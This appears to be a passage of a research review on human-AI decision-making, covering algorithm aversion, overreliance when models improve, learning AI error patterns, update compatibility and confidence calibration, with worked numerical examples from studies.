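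Confident people don't always ignore advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) used the same kind of photograph task with 377 people and recorded 60,252 pairs of beliefs, from before and after people saw which age group an AI rated more likely. People changed their beliefs most when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them. Standard belief updating predicts the reverse. Evidence that triples the odds should raise a 50% belief by 25 points, to 75%, but a 5% belief by only about 9 points. Perhaps people who were nearly certain took the contradiction as a sign that they had missed something.

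### When is it right to overrule a better model?

In an invented set of 100 yes-or-no cases, a doctor is right in 80 and a model in 90. They disagree in 18 cases, where the model is right 14 times and the doctor 4 times. If the doctor always overrules the model, their accuracy stays at 80%, but if they always follow it, their accuracy rises to 90%. It would reach 94% if they could overrule the model only in the four cases where they are right and it is wrong.

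When a person and a model disagree in a yes-or-no task, the more accurate of the two must be right most of the time. A person who overrules a better model at every disagreement therefore lowers accuracy, but one who overrules it selectively raises accuracy if they are right more than half the times they overrule it.

In the student forecasting task, people had little reason to overrule the model, because it used the same facts they did. Doctors often have information that a model lacks, such as the patient's history.

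Limiting people to small adjustments won't suit every company. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study of supply-chain companies by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in which experts' large adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts reduced the error but their small ones didn't help. A rule that allowed only small changes would have blocked the useful ones. A company whose forecasters often have important information that the algorithm lacks might do better to allow a few changes of any size.

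People may also reject advice for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) includes moral or emotional qualms and the desire for control among its explanations. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) studies workers' concerns about their image. Its treatment group relied on AI less than its control group, and the difference was about the same as randomly overruling 14% of the recommendations that the control group accepted. A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily address any of these concerns.

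### Rejected alerts in a hospital

These causes are much harder to tell apart outside the laboratory. In the pulmonary embolism study, which included 62,915 scans from the period with AI, the share of positive AI flags that radiologists rejected fell from 30% to 12% by the second year. This does not necessarily contradict the laboratory finding that experience with an algorithm makes people less willing to use it. Participants in those experiments learned the actual outcome after every forecast, while a radiologist may never find out whether a rejected flag was correct.

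Rejection rates varied widely among radiologists. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that the median rate fell from around 20% to zero over five years. The 95th-percentile rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose back to about 50%. On average, women rejected 11.6% of positive flags and men rejected 18.0%, while experience made no clear difference.

Some of this spread is probably due to chance. In the AI period, the median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, and the AI flagged about 11% of all scans. At those rates, a radiologist would see about seven positive flags a year, so rejecting one more would raise their rejection rate for the year by 14 percentage points.

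The software also recorded how often radiologists hovered over the image behind an alert. Those who did so for about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of positive flags. Those who did so for 8% of alerts and those who did so for 45% both agreed with only 81%. The researchers suggest that the 8% group bypassed the AI, while the 45% group examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. If so, two radiologists could reject the same share of flags, one out of distrust and the other after careful checking.

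Follow-up scans might seem to offer a way to find out who was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan involved AI, 1,375 (3.8%) had another within 30 days. The table shows what the later scans found, according to the original diagnosis:

| First scan | Later scan: both found a clot | Later scan: neither found a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI found a clot | 30.8% | 65.4% |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 14.6% | 54.2% |

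In another 31.2% of the cases where only the radiologist had found a clot, the later scan gave the same split result.

The later scans are weak evidence that the radiologists were right about two-thirds of the flags they rejected. The percentages imply that only about 26 patients with a rejected flag had a later scan, and that the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on that scan in about 8 of them. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 50%, compared with the reported 30.8%. Doctors also don't choose patients for repeat scans at random. They may have ordered them for patients who were getting worse, which would make missed clots more common among these patients than among the rest.

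A clot may also have formed between the two scans, or an earlier one may have dissolved, especially if the patient received treatment. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36.1% of follow-up scans. A negative second scan is therefore weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong.

These scans show that some disputed diagnoses changed, and that at least a few rejected flags were followed by a clot that both the radiologist and the AI identified. But they aren't enough to determine how often the radiologists were right to reject the AI. To measure that, independent experts would have to review a random sample of the original disputed scans without knowing the radiologist's conclusion or the AI's output.

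### How aversion can reverse a ranking

If people abandon a model because of the errors they notice, the model with fewer errors can end up helping less. In an invented example, doctors are right 80% of the time alone, and a hospital can give them one of two models. The first makes fewer errors, but some are absurd, such as marking a clot outside the body. The second makes more errors, but they all look reasonable. After a few months, some doctors have given up on their model, while the rest always follow it:

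| | Model with glaring errors | Model with subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 92% | 88% |
| Share of doctors still using it | 40% | 90% |
| Average accuracy of all doctors | 84.8% | 87.2% |

If h is the doctors' accuracy alone, m is the model's accuracy and u is the share of doctors who use it, then:

Average accuracy = h + u(m − h)

The first model would add 12 points if every doctor kept using it, and the second would add 8. But only 40% of doctors keep using the first, so it adds 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points, while 90% keep using the second, which adds 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The first would be the better choice if more than 60% of doctors kept using it.

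Abandoning the first model is especially wasteful because its glaring errors are the easiest to catch. If half of its errors are absurd, doctors who correct all of those and follow the rest of its advice will be right 96% of the time.

None of the experiments above tests this reversal directly. Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether people saw the model perform, but not how accurate it was or how bad its errors looked. People who had seen it perform thought it more likely to make a really bad estimate, with an average rating of 4.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.8 among those who had not. A direct test would randomly assign people to models that differ in accuracy and in how obvious their errors are, then measure how many people keep using each model and how accurate their decisions become.

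Greater accuracy will often reduce aversion, because people see fewer errors. Over 15 cases, someone has a 46% chance of seeing no errors from a model that is right 95% of the time, but only a 9% chance with one that is right 85% of the time. The more accurate model could therefore plausibly cause more aversion only if each of its errors put people off enough to outweigh how rare those errors are.

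## Can a more accurate model make people less careful?

When a model rarely errs, people have less reason to abandon it but also less reason to check its advice. If checking takes effort and almost never turns up a mistake, a sensible person will check less and miss more of the remaining mistakes. The team becomes less accurate only if those extra misses outnumber the errors the better model avoids.

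### The effort trade-off

Suppose a model is wrong in a share p of cases, and a person who puts effort e into checking catches a share q(e) of its errors. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, assume that checking never spoils a correct answer, so:

Team accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q(e))

If a correct decision is worth V to the person and effort costs them c(e), they will keep adding effort until a little more of it costs as much as it is expected to gain:

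c′(e) = V × p × q′(e)

Here c′(e) is the cost of a little more effort, and q′(e) is how much that effort raises the catch rate. The gain is multiplied by p because checking only helps when the model is wrong, so halving the model's error rate halves the return to checking.

The team's error rate is p(1 − q). It rises if the share of errors that people miss grows by a larger factor than the model's error rate shrinks. For example, if a new model makes half as many errors, people have to miss more than twice as large a share of them. For a small improvement, the condition is:

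p × q′(e) × de/dp > 1 − q(e)

The left side is the number of extra errors people miss because they check less, and the right side is the number of errors the team avoids because the model is more accurate.

In an invented example, V is 1, the catch rate equals the effort, and effort costs e²/8. The person then chooses e = 4p:

| Model's error rate | Errors caught | Team accuracy | Person's payoff after effort |
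|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 96.0% | 0.880 |
| 15% | 60% | 94.0% | 0.895 |
| 10% | 40% | 94.0% | 0.920 |
| 5% | 20% | 96.0% | 0.955 |
| 2% | 8% | 98.2% | 0.981 |

Cutting the model's error rate from 20% to 10% lowers the team's accuracy by two percentage points. With these costs, a more accurate model makes the team less accurate whenever people catch more than half of the errors.

The result depends on how the burden of checking grows. Suppose each extra minute of checking is equally burdensome and finds the same fraction of the remaining errors. As the model improves, the person cuts back on checking just enough to cancel the improvement, so the team's error rate stays constant until they stop checking altogether. After that, any further improvement in the model's accuracy raises the team's accuracy by the same amount.

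Even when accuracy falls, the person in the example is better off with the better model, because the effort they save is worth more to them than the accuracy they lose. Patients and employers may disagree. Cutting the model's error rate from 20% to 10% saves effort worth 0.06 per case and adds two mistakes per 100 cases. A hospital that values its radiologists' effort as much as they do should therefore prefer the worse model only if a mistake is more than three times as bad for the hospital as for the radiologist.

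People can also spend the time they save on more cases. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited hours who sets up each project, lets an AI attempt it and then reviews the result. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always increases the number of successful projects, but it can lower the share of projects that succeed. For example, with a set-up time of 1 in their formula, 68% of projects succeed without AI, at a rate of 0.32 successes per unit of time. With an AI that is right half the time, the worker does best by not reviewing, so 50% succeed, but the rate rises to 0.50.

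A worker who overestimates the AI can complete fewer successful projects after switching to a more accurate model. Suppose they think the AI's ability grows twice as fast with scale as it does. With an AI that is right 18% of the time, they complete 0.34 successful projects per unit of time. After an upgrade to one that is right 29% of the time, they believe it is right 50% of the time, so they stop reviewing its work and the rate falls to 0.29. Underestimating the AI slows the gains from better models but doesn't reverse them.

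### Paying people to keep checking

An employer could pay people more for correct decisions, but the payment has to grow as the model improves. In the formula above, the reward must be ten times as large to keep effort constant when the model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%. Bastani and Cachon called this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. Yin and colleagues prove that it affects every payment scheme based only on accuracy. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the cost of sustaining a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. More complex schemes can slow this growth but not stop it.

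Their solution is to plant errors. The employer gives the person deliberately wrong AI output in a share ρ of cases and pays a bonus b for each one they correct. Someone who cares only about their average earnings then chooses effort so that:

c′(e) = ρ × b × q′(e)

With planted errors, people's reason to check no longer depends on the model's own error rate, so it doesn't weaken as the model improves. This works only if people can't tell planted errors from real cases. A hospital would also need a reliable way to stop the planted errors from affecting patients.

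Experimental evidence on incentives is limited but encouraging. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an image-classification experiment with 180 people in which dynamic incentives reduced overreliance and improved the team's performance. Static incentives led people to game the scheme.

### The recruiter experiment

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the best-known test of whether better AI makes people careless, starts from a model in which a person can either rely on an AI's signal or make the effort to find the right answer for certain. People always make the effort when the AI is useless and never need to when it is perfect, so they make mistakes only when its accuracy is somewhere in between. Assuming that effort always finds the right answer keeps the mathematics simple, and Dell'Acqua argues that a better AI could still lead to worse decisions if effort improved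 people's accuracy without guaranteeing the right answer. But the assumption also implies that algorithm aversion can only improve decisions, which is clearly not true in general.

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform, at an average of $40.25 an hour plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested adults' maths skills, so each decision had a right answer.

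The recruiters received either no AI advice or advice from an AI that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or perfect, and they were told roughly how accurate it was. They did four applications without AI and eight with it, getting feedback after each. The main results cover the last 32, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table adds the paper's estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI:

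| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score from 1 to 10, weighted by confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often and spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI. The time difference was highly significant, but the number of clicks to reveal more information did not differ significantly.

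The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the better AI were correct one percentage point less often, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). They also did 0.21 points worse on the 10-point score, which rewards confident correct answers and penalises confident wrong ones, but this result was borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more control variables). The clearest difference may therefore be in how confident recruiters were when they were right or wrong, rather than in how often they were right.

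Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's advantage. It raised their score by 0.29 points compared with no AI, and the better AI raised it by only 0.06. For less experienced recruiters, the gains were 0.12 and 0.07. But the less experienced group had only 49 people, and the difference between 0.29 and 0.12 is well within the margin of error. According to the abstract, recruiters with the weaker AI improved over time, but their advantage over recruiters without AI was almost the same in the first half of the main task (0.295) as in the second (0.302).

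### Did the recruiters fall asleep?

Recruiters with the better AI were right only 74% of the time. They would have been right about 85% of the time if they had copied it, so blind copying can't explain their low accuracy. Collins (2024) makes this point in *Human-AI collaboration* and concludes that removing the recruiters would be better for such a simple prediction task. Even recruiters with a perfect AI did no better than the 85%-accurate AI would have done alone.

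The table gives a rough estimate of how often recruiters were right to overrule the AI, assuming that following its advice means making the same decision. Out of 100 applications, the better AI made 15 errors. Recruiters corrected about 8 of these but wrongly overruled the AI on about 18 other applications. The weaker AI made 25 errors, of which recruiters corrected about 24, but they wrongly overruled it on about 23 other applications.

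The catch rate was therefore much lower with the better AI, as the effort argument predicts. But recruiters who were right only 72% of the time unaided caught nearly all of the weaker AI's errors, so those errors may have been unusually easy to spot. The two AIs were different algorithms and differed in the kinds of errors they made as well as the number, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recruiters' effort from the effect of how hard the errors were to spot.

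Collins also points out that the instructions differed in tone. They described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". This wording could have affected participants' behaviour. Collins expects the differences in time and effort to replicate but not the difference in accuracy.

There appears to be no published replication. The study dates from 2022, and *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a later article that Dell'Acqua co-wrote, still cites it as a working paper. Popular accounts have also overstated the result. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In the paper, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

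### Why rare failures are hard to catch

Even a careful person struggles to catch a very reliable model's errors, because when the two disagree, the person is usually the one who is wrong. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent of the model's. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, it is wrong in 69% of their disagreements. If it is wrong 1% of the time, it is wrong in only 8% of them. The person therefore needs much stronger evidence to overrule the more accurate model, and will miss some of its errors even if they follow the best possible rule.

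People also get little practice at catching errors when a model rarely makes them. Someone who reviews 200 cases with a model that is wrong 1% of the time has a 13% chance of never encountering an error. This is one reason researchers quoted in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) recommend testing how people respond to poor AI as well as good AI.

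The harm from a failure also depends on what the system automates. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes an earlier experiment on targeting decisions in which failures reduced accuracy more when the automation was highly reliable, especially if it recommended a decision instead of only supplying information. But low reliability worsened performance with both kinds of automation, so making a system less reliable is a poor way to keep people alert.

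Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long worried about overreliance. Qi and Wang cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that it affects even trained experts and that standard interventions don't eliminate it. In a 2025 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Human-Machine Systems*, Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey examined why highly reliable decision support often leads to suboptimal performance. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites that paper for the finding that people assisted by a more accurate AI often do worse than the AI alone.

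In-Mind argues that people overruling AI needlessly is now a bigger problem than people trusting it blindly. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and they tend to underestimate the AI even after seeing its accuracy. This fits the recruiters, who overruled a nearly perfect AI in about 15% of cases after reading that it was right more than 99% of the time. The same person can also make both mistakes, checking too little to find the AI's errors and then overruling it on a hunch.

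### Doctors who didn't learn from their patients

People might still discover a model's errors by seeing what happens after they follow its advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two experiments, reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (*PLOS Digital Health*, 2026). They used an online survey platform to recruit people who said they were doctors, and analysed data from 223 of them.

Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor chose whether to treat each patient, then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

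In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct answer was 50 for both groups.

The doctors' choices made the labels look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. To notice this, a doctor would have to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but the average doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

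In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug, so the drug had no effect. The doctors still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero for both groups. Recovery rates no longer differed between the groups, but the doctors saw about twice as many treated patients recover in the group they treated more often.

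Vinas and colleagues never varied the AI's quality, so their experiments don't show that better AI makes people less careful. They also had no group that received the same labels from a person, and in their earlier work, members of the public made the same mistake with labels that weren't described as coming from an AI. The doctors knew nothing about the disease and had no medical history to consult, so it was reasonable for them to defer to the labels at first. The results do show that feedback may fail to correct misplaced trust when the AI's advice affects which outcomes people see.

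### How general is the effect?

If people never overrule correct advice, reduced checking cannot make the team less accurate than the model alone. A better model can then reduce the team's accuracy only if the team was already more accurate with the old model than the new model is alone. The invented example meets this condition, since the team was right 96% of the time with the old model and the new model alone is right 90% of the time. The recruiters fell well short of it, with 75% accuracy using the weaker AI compared with 85% for the better AI alone.

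Many teams don't meet it either. In the meta-analyses, when an AI was better than a person, the team usually did worse than the AI, so a still better AI would outperform that team even if nobody checked its work. The risk is greater where people add a lot, as the endoscopists did with their 73% accurate tool. In their seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which people correct an AI less often when it is much better than they are, making synergy harder to achieve. But a team can lose synergy without losing accuracy, and people may correct a strong AI less often because its remaining errors are harder to see.

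Effort also doesn't always fall much as models improve. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber had 36 people look for financial fraud with a system. They told some people that it was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, and didn't disclose its reliability to others. Only those told that it was 100% reliable systematically followed its suggestions. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed smaller differences, but the people told 90% showed no sign of wholesale copying. In ChatBench, people responded to wrong advice in much the same way whether it came from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama model. In Moehring's fact-checking experiment, effort fell, but the better information still helped overall.

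It is therefore likely that people often check better models less, but there is little evidence that this commonly makes their decisions worse. The recruiter experiment is the most direct test, but its accuracy result is too fragile to support a general rule. A hospital has the most reason to worry when its current team clearly outperforms the new model alone, because the team's advantage depends on checking, which the new model may discourage.

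## Can people tell when the model is wrong?

Checking every case is tiring, but a person who knows where a model tends to fail can check only those cases and accept the rest. Researchers call this knowledge a *mental model*, a person's working idea of when the AI is right or wrong. For example, a radiologist might have learned that the software is reliable except on scans blurred by movement. They could then catch most of its errors with little effort, even if it makes many.

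To tell when a model is wrong, people can learn from experience where it fails, or they can rely on the confidence it displays. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily make either easier.

### Learning the pattern of errors

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn such patterns. Players in their online game work on an assembly line with an AI called Marvin, which labels each object, such as a small blue square, as defective or not defective. The player can accept the label or press a "compute" button, which always gives the correct label. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents. Computing earns nothing, which represents the effort of doing the work oneself. The player sees the result after each choice.

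The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so players couldn't learn to spot defects, only when Marvin was wrong. In the simplest versions, Marvin was wrong on every object that fitted a rule, such as all small circles, and right on everything else. The researchers call the dividing line between a model's right and wrong answers its *error boundary*.

One player's record shows how gradual this learning can be. Marvin was wrong on all small circles. The player first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and separately learned to override it on those. After another mistake on a small red circle, the player worked out that the colour didn't matter and made no more.

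Players learned simple error patterns more easily, scoring higher when the model's errors followed one rule, such as failing on red squares, than when they followed two, such as failing on red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. Bansal and colleagues point out that extra features can make a model more accurate but its errors harder for people to learn.

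Players had the most trouble telling when Marvin was wrong if some of its errors fell outside the rule. When it was wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and none of the others, the share of players who made the right choice rose as the game went on. When it was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share stayed close to 50%.

The paper concludes that systems with the same accuracy can lead to different team performance, but the version with scattered errors was probably also less accurate. If the rule covered a fifth of the objects in both versions, Marvin would be wrong on 20% of objects with the clean rule and 29% with the scattered errors. Scattered errors also lower the average score of a player who knows the rule perfectly from 4 cents to 1 cent per accepted object.

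Each condition had only 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed people who tried and failed to learn. The experiment is good evidence that people struggle to learn scattered errors, but it doesn't measure how much these errors reduce a team's performance at equal accuracy. Later research hasn't filled this gap, since *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

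### What predictability is worth

The game's payoffs can at least show how large the effect could be. A player who accepts a label that is right with probability p earns, on average:

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

This is positive only if p is above 80%, so a player who accepts every label from an 80% accurate AI earns nothing on average. But if all of the AI's errors follow a rule that the player knows, then for every 100 labels the player accepts the 80 correct ones, computes the other 20, and earns $3.20.

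| AI | Best average earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|
| 80% accurate, errors follow a known rule | $3.20 |
| 80% accurate, errors follow no pattern | $0 |
| 90% accurate, errors follow no pattern | $2.00 |
| 96% accurate, errors follow no pattern | $3.20 |

An AI with unpredictable errors would have to be right 96% of the time to be as useful as one that is right 80% of the time and fails predictably. The gap depends on how much a mistake costs. If accepting a wrong label cost only 4 cents, 90% accuracy would be enough. Real errors are rarely this predictable, and people make mistakes while learning when the AI fails, so predictability will usually be worth less in practice.

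### When an update moves the errors

A user's mental model of an AI, even a good one, can go out of date when developers replace the AI with a more accurate version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will soon return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients.

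Suppose that among 1,000 patients, the old version made 50 errors, all on younger patients. The doctor checked those patients carefully and caught 40 of the errors, leaving 10. The new version makes 20 errors, all on elderly patients, whom the doctor no longer checks. The team now makes 20 errors instead of 10, even though the AI is more accurate.

The researchers tested this with the Marvin game. Players completed 150 rounds, and an update halfway through raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the errors still followed the same rule. For others, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, for example only small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For a third group, the update introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously gotten right.

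Players scored higher after updates that introduced no new errors. But players whose update introduced new errors had to learn a new rule, so they scored lower than players who kept the old, less accurate version. This experiment is one of the few with people that vary the model while keeping the task fixed.

However, the game made such a reversal likely. A player who knew the rule perfectly could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the update was worth at most about 15 cents, less than the 16 cents lost by accepting a single new error. Scores stabilised again once players adjusted. With a longer game or a larger improvement, the more accurate version could have earned players more than the old one.

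For a hospital, the danger is therefore greatest when updates are frequent, when each one improves accuracy only slightly, and when mistakes have serious consequences. The danger also depends on how quickly doctors learn of mistakes. The players saw the result of every choice, while the doctor in the example might wait weeks to learn that a patient had returned.

### Measuring and improving compatibility

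Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what worked before with a *compatibility score*:

Compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. The researchers calculated it for two kinds of model on three real datasets, training the old version on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000:

| Model and dataset | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility |
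|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Linear, credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Linear, deaths in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Neural network, reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Neural network, credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Neural network, deaths in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

Every new version had a higher AUC, but each got wrong at least 24% of the cases the old version had gotten right. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for mature products. A model trained on 200 examples gets many cases right by luck, and a better model won't necessarily get those same cases right.

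A high score can also be misleading when models are very accurate. In the doctor's example, the old version is right about 950 patients and the new one is right about 930 of those, so compatibility is 98%, even though all of the new version's errors are on patients the old version got right. The score doesn't show where these new errors are, which the doctor needs to know.

Ordinary training pays no attention to compatibility, because log loss doesn't depend on what an earlier version got right. The researchers therefore add a penalty:

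New loss = log loss + w × (log loss on cases the old version got right)

The weight w (the paper writes λ with a subscript) controls how much compatibility matters. With w = 1, the loss for a mistake is twice as large on a case that the old version got right. If the new version gives the true answer a probability of 10%, the loss is 4.61 on such a case and 2.30 on any other. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old version's probabilities, but this encourages it to copy the old version's errors too.

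On all three datasets, a moderate penalty made the linear models more compatible with little loss of performance, so a developer could often avoid some of the disruption from an update. Very high compatibility reduced performance more. The simulated updates didn't involve users, so the results don't show how much a given increase in compatibility would help a team.

The penalty also treats all of the old version's correct answers alike, including those that users never trusted. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting the update to each user. The trade-off between accuracy and compatibility improved by about 4% for some users and 61% for another, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the user.

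### Showing more confidence than the model has

If a model's stated confidence showed people when to check its advice, they wouldn't have to learn its errors from experience. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made better decisions when the display exaggerated the confidence of the advice, even though calibrating it seems the obvious choice for developers.

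The participants were members of the public who chose between two possible answers to each question. They identified the period of a painting or the city in a photograph, judged whether an online comment was sarcastic, and used census data to guess whether someone had a high income. They marked their answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their answer.

The "AI" was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people who had worked without advice. This gave the researchers advice that was usually more confident on easier questions and roughly calibrated. Before changing the display, they collected data on how people used it:

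| Task | People alone | People with advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

The advice helped people on all four tasks, but they would have done better still by following it every time. The researchers had told them it was about 80% accurate, which understated its accuracy on the paintings and the cities.

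The researchers then built a two-stage model of people's behaviour. The first stage predicts whether someone will change their answer, which people did about half the time. The second predicts how far they will move it if they do. Both stages use the person's initial answer, the advice, and personal details such as age and sex.

The researchers used these simulated people to find the most useful way to transform the displayed confidence. The transformation never changed which answer the advice favoured. It only changed the log odds of that answer:

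Displayed log odds = α × original log odds + β

Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. Setting both to 1 raises a confidence of 50% to 73%, 60% to 80%, and 80% to 92%. The best values in the simulation included a large β, so even low-confidence advice came with a fairly high displayed confidence. This makes sense if people mostly ignore advice when the displayed confidence is low.

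The researchers then randomly assigned people to the original or the exaggerated display. They recruited 50 people in the United States for each of the four tasks, and 50 in the UK for each of two. Accuracy was higher with the exaggerated display on nearly all of the US tasks. In the UK, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities, or 5.2 points overall. The UK groups were small, but the effect on accuracy was also statistically significant in the combined US and UK data (p = 0.009).

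The gain probably came from getting participants to use advice they had been underusing. The advice was more accurate than the participants on every task, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. The UK gain was larger for paintings, where unaided people had trailed the advice by 26 points in the earlier data. If people already trusted the model too much, or knew more than it did, the same display would make them rely on it more when they should rely on it less. Someone who sensibly accepts advice above some confidence threshold would also start accepting answers they should have checked.

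Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that exaggerating a model's confidence can mislead its users. They say the method isn't currently suitable for practical use, and present it as evidence that developers should take human behaviour into account. They tested no experts and didn't study how people adapt over time. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't discover that the display was exaggerated. A doctor who learned that "92%" meant 80% might start to discount every number on the screen.

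### Why calibration on average isn't enough

Calibrated confidence can also mislead people who give the advice plenty of weight. As the invented set of 20 cases showed, a model can be calibrated overall but misleading for particular combinations of its confidence and the doctor's.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that a rational doctor becomes more willing to treat a patient as either the doctor's own confidence or the AI's rises. It proves that, in some situations, no doctor who behaves this way can make the best use of a perfectly calibrated AI.

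The table below uses the structure of an example from their proof, with invented percentages. There are six equally common combinations of the doctor's and the AI's confidence that a patient will benefit. Each cell gives the share of patients who actually benefit.

| Doctor's confidence | AI gives 50% | AI gives 60% | AI gives 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | n/a | n/a |
| Medium | 30% | 90% | n/a |
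| High | 90% | 30% | 90% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated because the average of each column matches the confidence at the top. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since 30% of patients benefit when it is low, 60% when it is medium and 70% when it is high.

The best policy is to treat only patients in the three cells marked 90%, which gives the right decision 80% of the time. But under this policy, when the AI gives 60%, the doctor should treat if their own confidence is medium and not if it is high. A doctor is unlikely to think of such a strange rule. If the doctor must never become less willing to treat as confidence rises, the best policy is to treat patients in the cell marked "high" and "60%" as well, which is right only 73% of the time.

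Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure this conflict with the *maximum alignment error*. Let h be the person's confidence in a positive outcome and a the AI's:

Maximum alignment error = largest value of P(positive | a, h) − P(positive | a′, h′), where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

If the person and the AI are each at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, positive outcomes should be at least as common in the first group. The alignment error is the size of the largest exception to this rule. In the table, it is 90% − 30%, or 0.60. If there are no exceptions, a rational person can make the best possible decisions with the two confidence values. If there are exceptions, any unavoidable loss they cause is at most proportional to the alignment error.

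Their solution is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, the AI would display the percentage in each cell, and the doctor could simply treat everyone above 50%. The doctor has to state their confidence before seeing the AI's, and the developer needs enough past cases at every level of the doctor's confidence to estimate the percentages.

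Exaggerating the AI's confidence is a different remedy. The transformation that Vodrahalli and colleagues used keeps the AI's confidence values in the same order, so it doesn't change the alignment error. It can make people give the advice more weight, but it can't help a doctor whose own confidence conflicts with the AI's in the way the table shows.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for such conflicts in real decisions by reanalysing 15,063 predictions that 471 US participants made in the same four tasks. Alignment was nearly perfect for cities and worst for income. The cities task was also the only one where people with advice had a higher AUC than the advice alone. This fits the theory, but the four tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution about the conclusions.

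### Does better alignment help?

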